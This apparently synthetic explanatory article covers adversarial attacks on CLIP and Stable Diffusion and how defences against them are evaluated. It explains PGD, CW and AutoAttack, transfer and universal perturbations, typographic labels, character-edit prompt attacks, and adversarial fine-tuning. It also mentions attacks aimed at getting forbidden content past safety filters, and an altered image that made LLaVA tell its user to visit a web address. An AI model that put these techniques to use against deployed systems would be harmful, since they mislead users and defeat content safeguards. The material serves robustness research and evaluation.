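# Adversarial robustness of CLIP and diffusion models: attacks, defences and how they are evaluated

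## What are CLIP and Stable Diffusion, and what does it mean to attack them?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, generates an image from a text description, called a prompt. Anyone can download the weights of either model (the numbers it learned in training), and many other systems contain one of them.

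Both models fail easily on inputs chosen to make them fail. CLIP can mislabel a photograph after changes too slight for a person to notice, and Stable Diffusion can draw something different when one letter of the prompt is altered. Someone who controls part of the training data can also train failures into the model. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working under these attacks.

### How CLIP matches images with text

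CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They built several versions with different image encoders, two of which appear throughout the robustness literature. ViT-B/32 is a base-size "vision transformer" that reads the image in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and ViT-L/14 is a larger one that uses patches of 14 by 14. Researchers call their chosen image encoder the backbone.

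Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $\psi(t)$ for the embedding of text $t$. CLIP's measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) = \frac{\langle \phi(x),\psi(t)\rangle}{\|\phi(x)\|_2\,\|\psi(t)\|_2}$$

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths do not affect it.

Training is "contrastive" because the model learns by telling right pairings from wrong ones. Take a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. There are $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, multiplied by a learned scale, the loss is

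$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term trains the model to match each image to its own caption, and the second trains it to match each caption to its own image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to score each image's caption above 32,767 others. They had first tried training the model to predict the exact words of the caption, but found that much slower. The contrastive task requires only enough information about a picture to distinguish it from the rest of the batch, not a full description.

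A model trained in this way can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise, which is zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP embeds the resulting $K$ texts $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and the image. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s\,\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s\,\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_j))}}$$

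Here $s$ is the learned scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Their best model correctly labelled 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

In this formula, small changes to the embedding can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", the scale is 100, and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with "cat" and 0.25 with "dog". The gap of 0.05 becomes 5 in the exponent, and CLIP assigns "cat" a probability of about 99%. If an attacker lowers the first cosine by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, they become 0.27 and 0.28, and the probability of "dog" rises to about 73%.

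Once the user has fixed the class texts, their embeddings are constants, so CLIP acts as an ordinary image classifier. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial image for CLIP the same way as for any classifier, and points out that standard attacks find such images.

### How Stable Diffusion turns text into an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. A well-trained one can start from pure noise and produce a new image. Running this process on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved it into a compressed space. Stable Diffusion uses their design and has four parts, plus an optional fifth.

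The first component, the text encoder, is the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14 in version 1, and the developers left it unchanged during training, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published the weights. Classification with CLIP uses a single vector for the whole caption, but Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's longer output, which has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).

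The second part is an autoencoder, a pair of networks with no connection to CLIP. Its encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. The grid has one-eighth of the image's height and width and four values per cell, so a 512 by 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 by 64 latent (16,384 numbers).

The third part, a U-Net (a type of network that takes a grid and returns a grid of the same size), does the denoising. During training, the developers take the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mix it with random noise $\eta$. (Papers usually write the noise as ε, a letter that also stands for the attacker's budget.) Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the mixture at step $t$ as

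$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that the last step is almost all noise. The U-Net receives $z_t$, the step number and the text embedding $c$, and has to say which noise went in. Its loss is the squared error of that guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\eta - \eta_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

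The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with the queries $Q$ taken from the latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ taken from the text embedding, and $d$ the length of a query vector. In effect every location in the emerging picture draws on the tokens of the prompt that bear on it most.

To generate an image, the U-Net starts from random noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise in the latent and removes part of that noise. CompVis used fifty of these steps in its evaluations. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

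Guidance, the fourth part, is a rule for running the U-Net and has no weights of its own. At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\eta = \eta_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + g\,\big(\eta_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \eta_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

At $g=1$, this equals the prediction with the prompt. CompVis's example code uses $g=7.5$. For versions 1-3 and 1-4, the developers dropped the text from 10% of the training examples to train the U-Net to predict without a prompt. Guidance amplifies the text embedding's effect on the prediction, even when an attacker has shifted that embedding.

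The last step is an optional safety filter. It compares each finished image with a fixed, deliberately undisclosed list of unwanted concepts in CLIP's embedding space, according to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation. The filter is a separate program, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can decide whether to use it.

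### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can target CLIP and Stable Diffusion through their inputs, training data or weights.

| Point of access | CLIP | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the time of use | Pixels of the image; wording of the text | The prompt; in image editing, also the picture to edit |
| What the attacker tries to shift | The image or text embedding, so that the wrong pair lies closest | The text embedding or the latent, which steer the denoising steps |
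| Check on the output | None built in | Safety filter, if present |
| Training data | Image-caption pairs from the web | Image-caption pairs from the web; the few pictures a user supplies to teach the model a person or style |
| Published weights | A tampered copy offered for download | A tampered U-Net or text encoder offered for download |

The first row covers attacks at prediction time, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input that it handles wrongly. In attacks through training, the attacker changes the data or the training process, so the model's weights are already compromised when a user gives it an ordinary input. A common form is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

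A prediction-time attacker needs to get an input to the running system, while a poisoner needs access to the training data much earlier and may never touch the system itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control robots and other machines, concludes that success rates for the two kinds of attack cannot be compared directly because they measure different risks. It contrasts a backdoor that triggers one chosen behaviour with a printed patch that only degrades performance. Success rates for attacks on image models cannot be compared this way either.

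### What a threat model has to state

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which by convention specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a defence without a threat model is not a scientific claim, because either no experiment could refute it or almost any could. If the permitted changes are unlimited, an attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which would change the output of any working classifier without revealing a flaw in it.

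*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes two goals for attacks on a classifier $C$, given an image with true label $y$. An untargeted attack aims to produce an altered image $x'$ that receives any wrong label, so that $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack aims for $C(x') = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a label the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. The two terms have a different meaning in work on image generators. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, calls an attack untargeted if it makes the picture depart from the prompt, and targeted if it gets forbidden content past the safeguards. Truong and colleagues note that artists use the same techniques on their own pictures to hinder a diffusion model from imitating them, so the "attacker" need not be malicious.

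Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how each input value affects the result. In a black-box attack, the attacker must rely on the system's output or prepare the attack on another model. Some authors add a gray-box setting in between. For diffusion models, Truong and colleagues use the term for an attacker who sees the partly denoised images at each step but not the weights.

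Defences are usually tested against attackers with white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons: white-box access permits the strongest attacks, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Truong and colleagues call the black-box setting more realistic. That seems right for a commercial service behind a web page, but much less so for CLIP and Stable Diffusion themselves, whose weights anyone can download. A closed service built around a public CLIP encoder falls between the two settings, because the attacker has full knowledge of the encoder but none of the other components.

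The permitted change is easiest to state for images. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and an altered image $x'$ is within budget if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A digital image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to lie between 0 and 1, so a change of four levels is written as 4/255. With ε = 4/255, a pixel with values (120, 200, 64) may become anything from (116, 196, 60) to (124, 204, 68). Each value changes by at most 1.6% of the full range, which most people would not see. But the attacker may change every value at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that many CLIP models take in, has 150,528 of them. Schlarmann and colleagues call 4/255 standard for ImageNet. Many CLIP papers use 2/255 or 1/255 instead, and the difference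 matters a great deal when comparing results.

Text has no such natural scale, so a common substitute is to count edits. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) allows the attacker to insert, delete or replace $k$ characters, usually one or two. Even one edit can change the meaning of a prompt. If it turns "boat" into "goat", a generator that draws a goat is correct, and the attack should not count as successful. The paper's image-generation tests therefore exclude edits that create a new English word. Replacing whole words is riskier still, and the paper cites an earlier study in which 56.5% of such attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

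### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 test images correctly. A researcher then attacks each image within a stated budget, and the classifier still labels 40 of those 60 correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it labels correctly, is 60%. Its robust accuracy, the share of all 100 images it still labels correctly under attack, is 40%.

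The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and it depends on what counts as an attempt and as a success. If a model labels 60 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes 20 of those labels wrong, the ASR among initially correct images is 33%. Dividing by all 100 images gives 20%. Counting every wrong label after the attack, including the 40 that were wrong from the start, gives 60%. If the goal was a particular label and only 6 of the 20 changed images received it, the targeted ASR among initially correct images is 10%. An ASR reported without its denominator and success criterion could be any of these four numbers.

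Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. The measured figure is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack with the same budget might fool the model on more images, and those already misclassified would still count as failures. Careful papers therefore name the attack, most often projected gradient descent (PGD) or AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks.

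Undefended CLIP does far worse in real tests than in the example. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) reports results for ViT-B/32 under ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255. On Food101, which contains food photographs, accuracy falls from 83.9% to 0.7%, an ASR of about 99% on the images initially classified correctly. On Caltech101, which contains general objects, it falls from 85.7% to 14.7%, the least bad result among Fu's nine datasets. For the larger ViT-L/14, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a drop from 76.4% to 0.0% on ImageNet at 2/255.

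Robust accuracy is easier to interpret alongside clean accuracy. CLIP recognises only 20.1% of the aircraft models in another of Fu's datasets, against 87.4% of the cat and dog breeds in the Oxford pets collection. A defence with 15% robust accuracy would therefore preserve about three quarters of the correct answers on aircraft, but only about a sixth of those on pets.

None of this transfers neatly to Stable Diffusion, because a generated picture has no single correct label. A person or another model has to judge whether the attack worked, so the attack success rate depends on the judge as well as the denominator.

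### Why the two models belong together

The most obvious reason to study CLIP and Stable Diffusion together is that Stable Diffusion contains part of CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. Its successor, SDXL, uses that encoder and a larger one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The safety filter is also a CLIP model, since CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists ViT-L/14 as its parent. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-2B, a web collection of two billion image-text pairs. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that the collection's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which pairs to keep.

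Because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, an attacker can prepare an attack on it without running the full image generator. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used only the text encoders to search for one- and two-character edits that moved a prompt's CLIP embedding as far as possible from the original. They then fed the edited prompts to the full generator. In two of the five SDXL examples they display, changing two characters produced a picture that had nothing in common with the original.

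Defenders can use the same route. The group retrained the text encoders so that slightly misspelt prompts land close to the embedding of the correct spelling, then put them back into SDXL without changing the U-Net. Under attack, the resulting images matched the original captions better, as measured by a CLIP model. Schlarmann and colleagues had earlier done the equivalent with images. They tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures by passing the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Under attack at 4/255, its score for captioning photographs fell from 115.5 to 3.1. Replacing only the encoder with a hardened one raised the score under attack to 40.9, but lowered the score on unaltered pictures to 102.4.

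However, hardening CLIP helps another model only if that model uses the hardened encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 with one encoder hardened at a time. Hardening the image encoder raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 0.0% to 47.6% at 2/255, but accuracy on news articles with one altered character stayed at about 44.5%. Hardening the text encoder raised the news figure to 60.1% and left ImageNet at 0.0%. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with the text encoder only, so a more robust image encoder doesn't help when the model generates an image from a prompt, although it might make the safety filter harder to fool. When a user asks for an edit to an existing picture, that picture passes through the autoencoder, which CLIP's defences do not protect.

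## How does a small change to an image or its text mislead CLIP?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, whereas an attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The attacker can use the same software as training, because it can compute how the loss depends on each pixel value as well as on each weight.

### Raising the loss within a budget

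Write $f_k(x) = s\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$ for the scaled similarity between an image and the text of class $k$. Machine-learning papers call this number a logit. For an image with true label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x) = -f_y(x) + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

It is close to 0 when CLIP is nearly certain of the right class, and it grows as that certainty falls. The attacker's problem is

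$$\max_{x'}\; L(x',y) \quad\text{such that}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ 0 \le x'_i \le 1$$

A higher loss does not always change the prediction, but a loss above $\log K$ guarantees a wrong label, because the right class then has a probability below $1/K$ and some other class must have a higher probability.

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the pixels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

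$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x f_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Following this gradient lowers the image's similarity to the correct text and raises its similarity to the wrong ones, mostly to those that CLIP already considers likely.

A small invented example shows how little the image embedding has to move. Suppose the only classes are "apple" and "pear", and the embeddings have three numbers each:

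$$\psi(\text{apple}) = (1,0,0),\quad \psi(\text{pear}) = (0,1,0),\quad \phi(x) = (0.28,\,0.24,\,0.93)$$

All three vectors have a length very close to 1, so the cosines are 0.28 for "apple" and 0.24 for "pear". With a scale of 100, the logits are 28 and 24, which gives "apple" a probability of 98%.

Now suppose that the encoder is roughly linear near this image. Changing any one of the 150,528 pixel values by its full range would shift the difference between the two cosines by 0.0001, in favour of "pear" for some values and "apple" for others. A change of 1/255 in a single value does next to nothing. But the attacker knows the direction for every value, so all the small effects add up:

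$$150{,}528 \times 0.0001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.059$$

This is enough to turn a lead of 0.04 for "apple" into a lead of 0.019 for "pear". If the embedding moves to (0.2505, 0.2695, 0.93), it shifts by only about 4% of its length, but the probability of "pear" rises to 87%. If the changes had random directions, most of their effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.00015, nearly 400 times smaller.

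Small changes chosen to mislead CLIP reduce its accuracy far more than random noise does. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise of up to 4/255 to the test images of 16 datasets. Average accuracy was 61.5% without the noise and 61.6% with it. Changes of up to 1/255, chosen to cause errors, cut average accuracy to 2.7%.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

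The simplest attack spends the whole budget at once, by adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image. Its name is the fast gradient sign method. CLIP is not linear, however, so a direction computed at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time:

1. Start from the original image plus some random noise.
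2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, and keep only its sign.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Push any value that has left the budget back to its edge (the "projection"), then return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\!\left[x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)},y)\right)\right]$$

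With a budget of 4/255, the earlier pixel value of 120 may range from 116 to 124. If the random start puts it at 121 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2/255 move it to 123 and then 125, and the projection returns it to 124. The sign of the gradient is enough because the budget limits each value separately, so changing one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

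The starting noise varies between papers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) draws it uniformly from the whole budget, whereas *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts much closer to the original, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random starts around single images, using small networks that classify handwritten digits and tiny photographs. The runs ended at different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence does not rule out rare inputs with much higher loss that such attacks fail to find.

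### What the CW loss and AutoAttack add

PGD can fail to find adversarial images even when many exist. Croce and Hein trace many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, $1-p_y$ and every other $p_i$ in the gradient formula are close to zero. A small gradient doesn't hurt the attack, because PGD keeps only the sign, but rounding can turn it into exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, and a defence can cause it by accident by making the logits larger.

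The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, avoids the probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}(x,y) = \max_{i\neq y} f_i(x) - f_y(x)$$

The CW loss measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the right one, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Its gradient does not shrink as the classifier becomes more certain. In CLIP papers, a "10-step CW attack" with a stated ε generally means PGD with this loss instead of cross-entropy.

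Rescaling the logits still changes the size of the CW loss, so Croce and Hein divide by another difference of logits. With $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ for the classes with the highest and third-highest logits, their "difference of logits ratio" is

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}(x,y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i\neq y} f_i(x)}{f_{\pi_1}(x) - f_{\pi_3}(x)}$$

This loss is the same whether CLIP's scale is 1 or 100. It needs at least three classes, so an evaluator cannot use it on a two-class task.

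AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them when progress stalls, each time returning to the best image found so far. One of the two maximises cross-entropy, while the other uses a targeted form of the ratio loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. Square Attack needs no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 random changes per image, keeping those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

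Two defended classifiers in Croce and Hein's tests show why this variety of attacks matters. One, tested on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but fell to 0.00% under APGD with the targeted ratio loss. The other had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB fooled it on no additional images, but Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 defended models without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

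AutoAttack is a minimum test. A defence that alters the input at prediction time also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed against it. Some CLIP papers run only part of AutoAttack. Both Schlarmann and colleagues and Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured zero-shot robustness or captioning with APGD-based attacks and left out FAB and Square Attack.

### How undefended CLIP fares

When CLIP has no defence, the choice of attack makes little difference to its accuracy. Xing and colleagues gave the attacker CLIP's weights and ten steps per image, then measured its remaining accuracy.

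| Test images | Clean accuracy | PGD at 1/255 | CW at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 datasets | 61.51% | 2.70% | 3.54% | 0.09% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles, ten classes) | 96.40% | 11.00% | 12.23% | 0.16% |
| Caltech101 (general objects) | 85.66% | 14.67% | 20.88% | 0.59% |
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 1.15% | 1.46% | 0.00% |
| PCAM (microscope images of tissue, two classes) | 52.02% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

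The CW attack was slightly weaker than plain PGD here. CW has an advantage on models whose cross-entropy gradients vanish, and undefended CLIP is evidently not one of them. In the PCAM row, accuracy under attack is far below the roughly 50% that random guessing would achieve, because the attacker knows the true label and pushes each image away from it.

Larger encoders are vulnerable too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two large OpenCLIP models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, which correctly label 77.2% and 77.8% of unaltered ImageNet images. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, both models' accuracy fell to 0.0%.

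### Attacking the embedding without a label

The attacks above need the true label and the list of class texts. An attacker can do without both by pushing the image embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD solves this too, but it needs a random start. The distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the attack cannot move from there.

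The embedding is all that CLIP's image encoder passes on, so moving it can disrupt any task that uses it. Schlarmann and colleagues proved an inequality that makes the connection precise. They apply it to the embeddings of one image under two encoders, but it holds equally for the embeddings of two images under one encoder:

$$|\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2}{\max(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi(x')\|_2)}$$

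If an attack barely moves an image's embedding, the image's similarity to any text can't change much. But an attack that only lengthens the embedding can move it a long way without changing its cosine similarity to any text, so zero-shot classification is unaffected. The same attack could still affect models that describe images, because many of them use the embedding with its length included.

LLaVA and a similar model, OpenFlamingo, contain CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder with its weights unchanged. Because that encoder is public, an attacker can use it to alter an image without knowing which product will receive the image or what the user will ask, so one attack could affect many systems.

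With pixel changes of up to 2/255, OpenFlamingo's score for captioning photographs fell from 79.7 to 1.5 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. At 4/255, LLaVA's score on a standard set of questions about pictures fell from 74.5 to 0.0. Also at 4/255, an altered photograph of a busy street made LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address. These results show that small pixel changes pass through the encoder and disrupt the whole system. However, the attacker in those tests had the full model and used reference answers or a chosen output, so the scores do not measure the damage a label-free attack on the encoder alone would do.

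### Attacks that carry over to other models and images

A transfer attack uses one model to prepare an input that misleads another. It works when the two models respond to similar patterns. CLIP encoders may well do so when they are trained with the same kind of loss on similar web data. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than attacks prepared on the target model itself. For example, Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against attacks prepared on other networks.

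A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image. To make one that also transfers, the attacker averages the loss over $N$ images and $M$ available encoders, called surrogates:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_m(x_n+\delta)$$

Here $L_m$ is the attack's loss on encoder $m$. Computing the pattern takes a lot of compute, but applying it takes only one addition per pixel value and no access to the victim model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) applies this idea to CLIP, using surrogates from OpenCLIP, and tests the patterns on other encoders and datasets. It reports that using more surrogates improves transfer, including when the attack limits the total size of the change (the $L_2$ norm) and when it uses patches, which change a small region without the usual limit per pixel. A targeted version moves images towards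 a text the attacker chooses.

These patterns can still mislead encoders hardened by adversarial fine-tuning. *X-Transfer Attacks* found that patches and $L_2$ perturbations were more effective against these encoders than perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value, the kind used in most adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP. Robust accuracy at a per-pixel limit of 4/255 is therefore little indication of how well an encoder resists patches.

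An attack can also transfer between sets of labels. Dong and colleagues attacked hardened CLIP models using broad classes, such as "equine", and then tested the models on narrower ones, such as "horse" and "zebra". The models still gave many altered images the wrong narrow label, and did so more often at larger budgets. This suggests that keeping the list of class texts secret offers limited protection. It is not evidence of transfer to an unknown encoder, because Dong and colleagues had the models' weights.

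### Written words that override the object

In a typographic attack, the attacker writes the name of one object on a piece of paper and sticks the paper to another. This requires no gradients or computer. If a photograph shows a cat with a label reading "dog", CLIP may place the image closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a cat". The label is easy to see, but a person would still recognise the cat.

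Text in an image can mislead CLIP because the model learned to recognise written words during training. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a brand on a packet or the title on a book cover. Recognising those words helps to match the image with its caption, so contrastive training rewards it. The loss does not distinguish between a word that names the object and one that merely appears on it. The title of the 2023 paper *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* refers to captions that copy visible text.

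*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models on several tasks. It tested typographic attacks on classification using RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories with misleading printed or handwritten labels, and ImageNet pictures with wrong class names added digitally. Versions of CLIP hardened against pixel attacks averaged only 31.6% accuracy on RTA-100, less than ordinary CLIP. Hardening trains an encoder to ignore faint changes, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't help against large dark letters, but it is less clear why the hardened versions did worse than ordinary CLIP. Jia and colleagues attribute CLIP's failures to an over-reliance on local detail, including text, at the expense of the whole scene.

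SigLIP2, a more recent family of image-text models, did best in almost all of the classification tests, so models of this type are not all equally vulnerable to written words. SigLIP2 differs from CLIP in both its loss and its training data, and the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

### Changing a character in the text

A character either changes or stays the same, so the attacker cannot follow a gradient in tiny steps and has to try candidates. For a caption $S$ and at most $k$ edits, the label-free version of the attack is

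$$\min_{S'}\; \cos(\psi(S),\psi(S')) \quad\text{such that}\quad d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S,S')\le k$$

where $d_{\mathrm{Lev}}$, the Levenshtein distance, is the number of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a search called Charmer. It first tests every position in the text, including the gaps between characters, to find those where an edit has most effect. It then tries the whole alphabet at the best ones. For a caption of 40 characters there are 81 positions. With the 20 best of them and an alphabet of 100 characters, the search needs about 2,100 evaluations of the text encoder per edit, which is quick for a computer.

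A small edit to the text can have a large effect because CLIP splits text into tokens rather than reading it letter by letter. A misspelt word may split into different, less familiar pieces than the correct one, so the encoder receives a different sequence even though the word looks nearly the same to a person.

On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, a single edit lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 74.4% to 44.7%, and four edits lowered it to nearly zero. The larger OpenCLIP encoders did no better. The accuracy of ViT-H/14 fell from 71.1% to 37.6% after one edit. The test allowed edits that form new English words, so some of the articles may have changed in meaning as well as spelling.

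Abad Rocamora and colleagues excluded such edits from their image-search test. They used 1,000 captions as search queries and altered each one to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid". Before the attack, ViT-L/14 ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of the queries. One edit reduced this to 37.3%, and two edits to 30.7%. Pixel attacks cause larger losses, but this does not show that CLIP's text encoder is safer than its image encoder, because the number of text edits and the size of a pixel change cannot be compared directly. The attack matters most in practice where CLIP screens images for unwanted content, since an altered query could let some through.

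The same edits can also disrupt image generation, as the SDXL pictures described earlier show. For SDXL, the search lowers the average similarity across its two text encoders. The attack can fail because the search targets one summary vector per encoder, while the U-Net's cross-attention uses a separate vector for each token. An edited prompt can therefore have a low similarity score and still produce roughly the right picture. However, hardening the text encoders alone improved SDXL's pictures under attack, which indicates that much of the damage arises in the encoders.

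## How much robustness does adversarial training give CLIP, and at what cost?

In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image, then adjusts the model's weights so that it does better on the attacked version. Mądry and colleagues used this method to make small image classifiers more robust. Training CLIP like this from the start would mean attacking hundreds of millions of images, so researchers train the finished model a little further on attacked images instead, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

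Write $\theta$ for the weights of the image encoder. The training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x',y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, applied to whatever images the attack found. In practice the two alternate:

1. Take a batch of training images and run a few steps of PGD against the current encoder.
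2. Change the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
3. Discard those images and attack the next batch from scratch, because the new weights have different weak points.

The text encoder normally stays fixed during training. PGD doesn't find the true maximum loss, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that a stronger attack will fail.

### Three losses

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the method that later work on CLIP builds on. They called it TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Its loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image:

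$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x')$$

Training on ImageNet with this loss moves the embedding of each attacked image towards the text embedding of its correct class. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robust accuracy of over 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning. They used only two steps of PGD at 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results from the same loss with ten steps and a different optimiser, so a TeCoA baseline may be weak because it uses the original settings.

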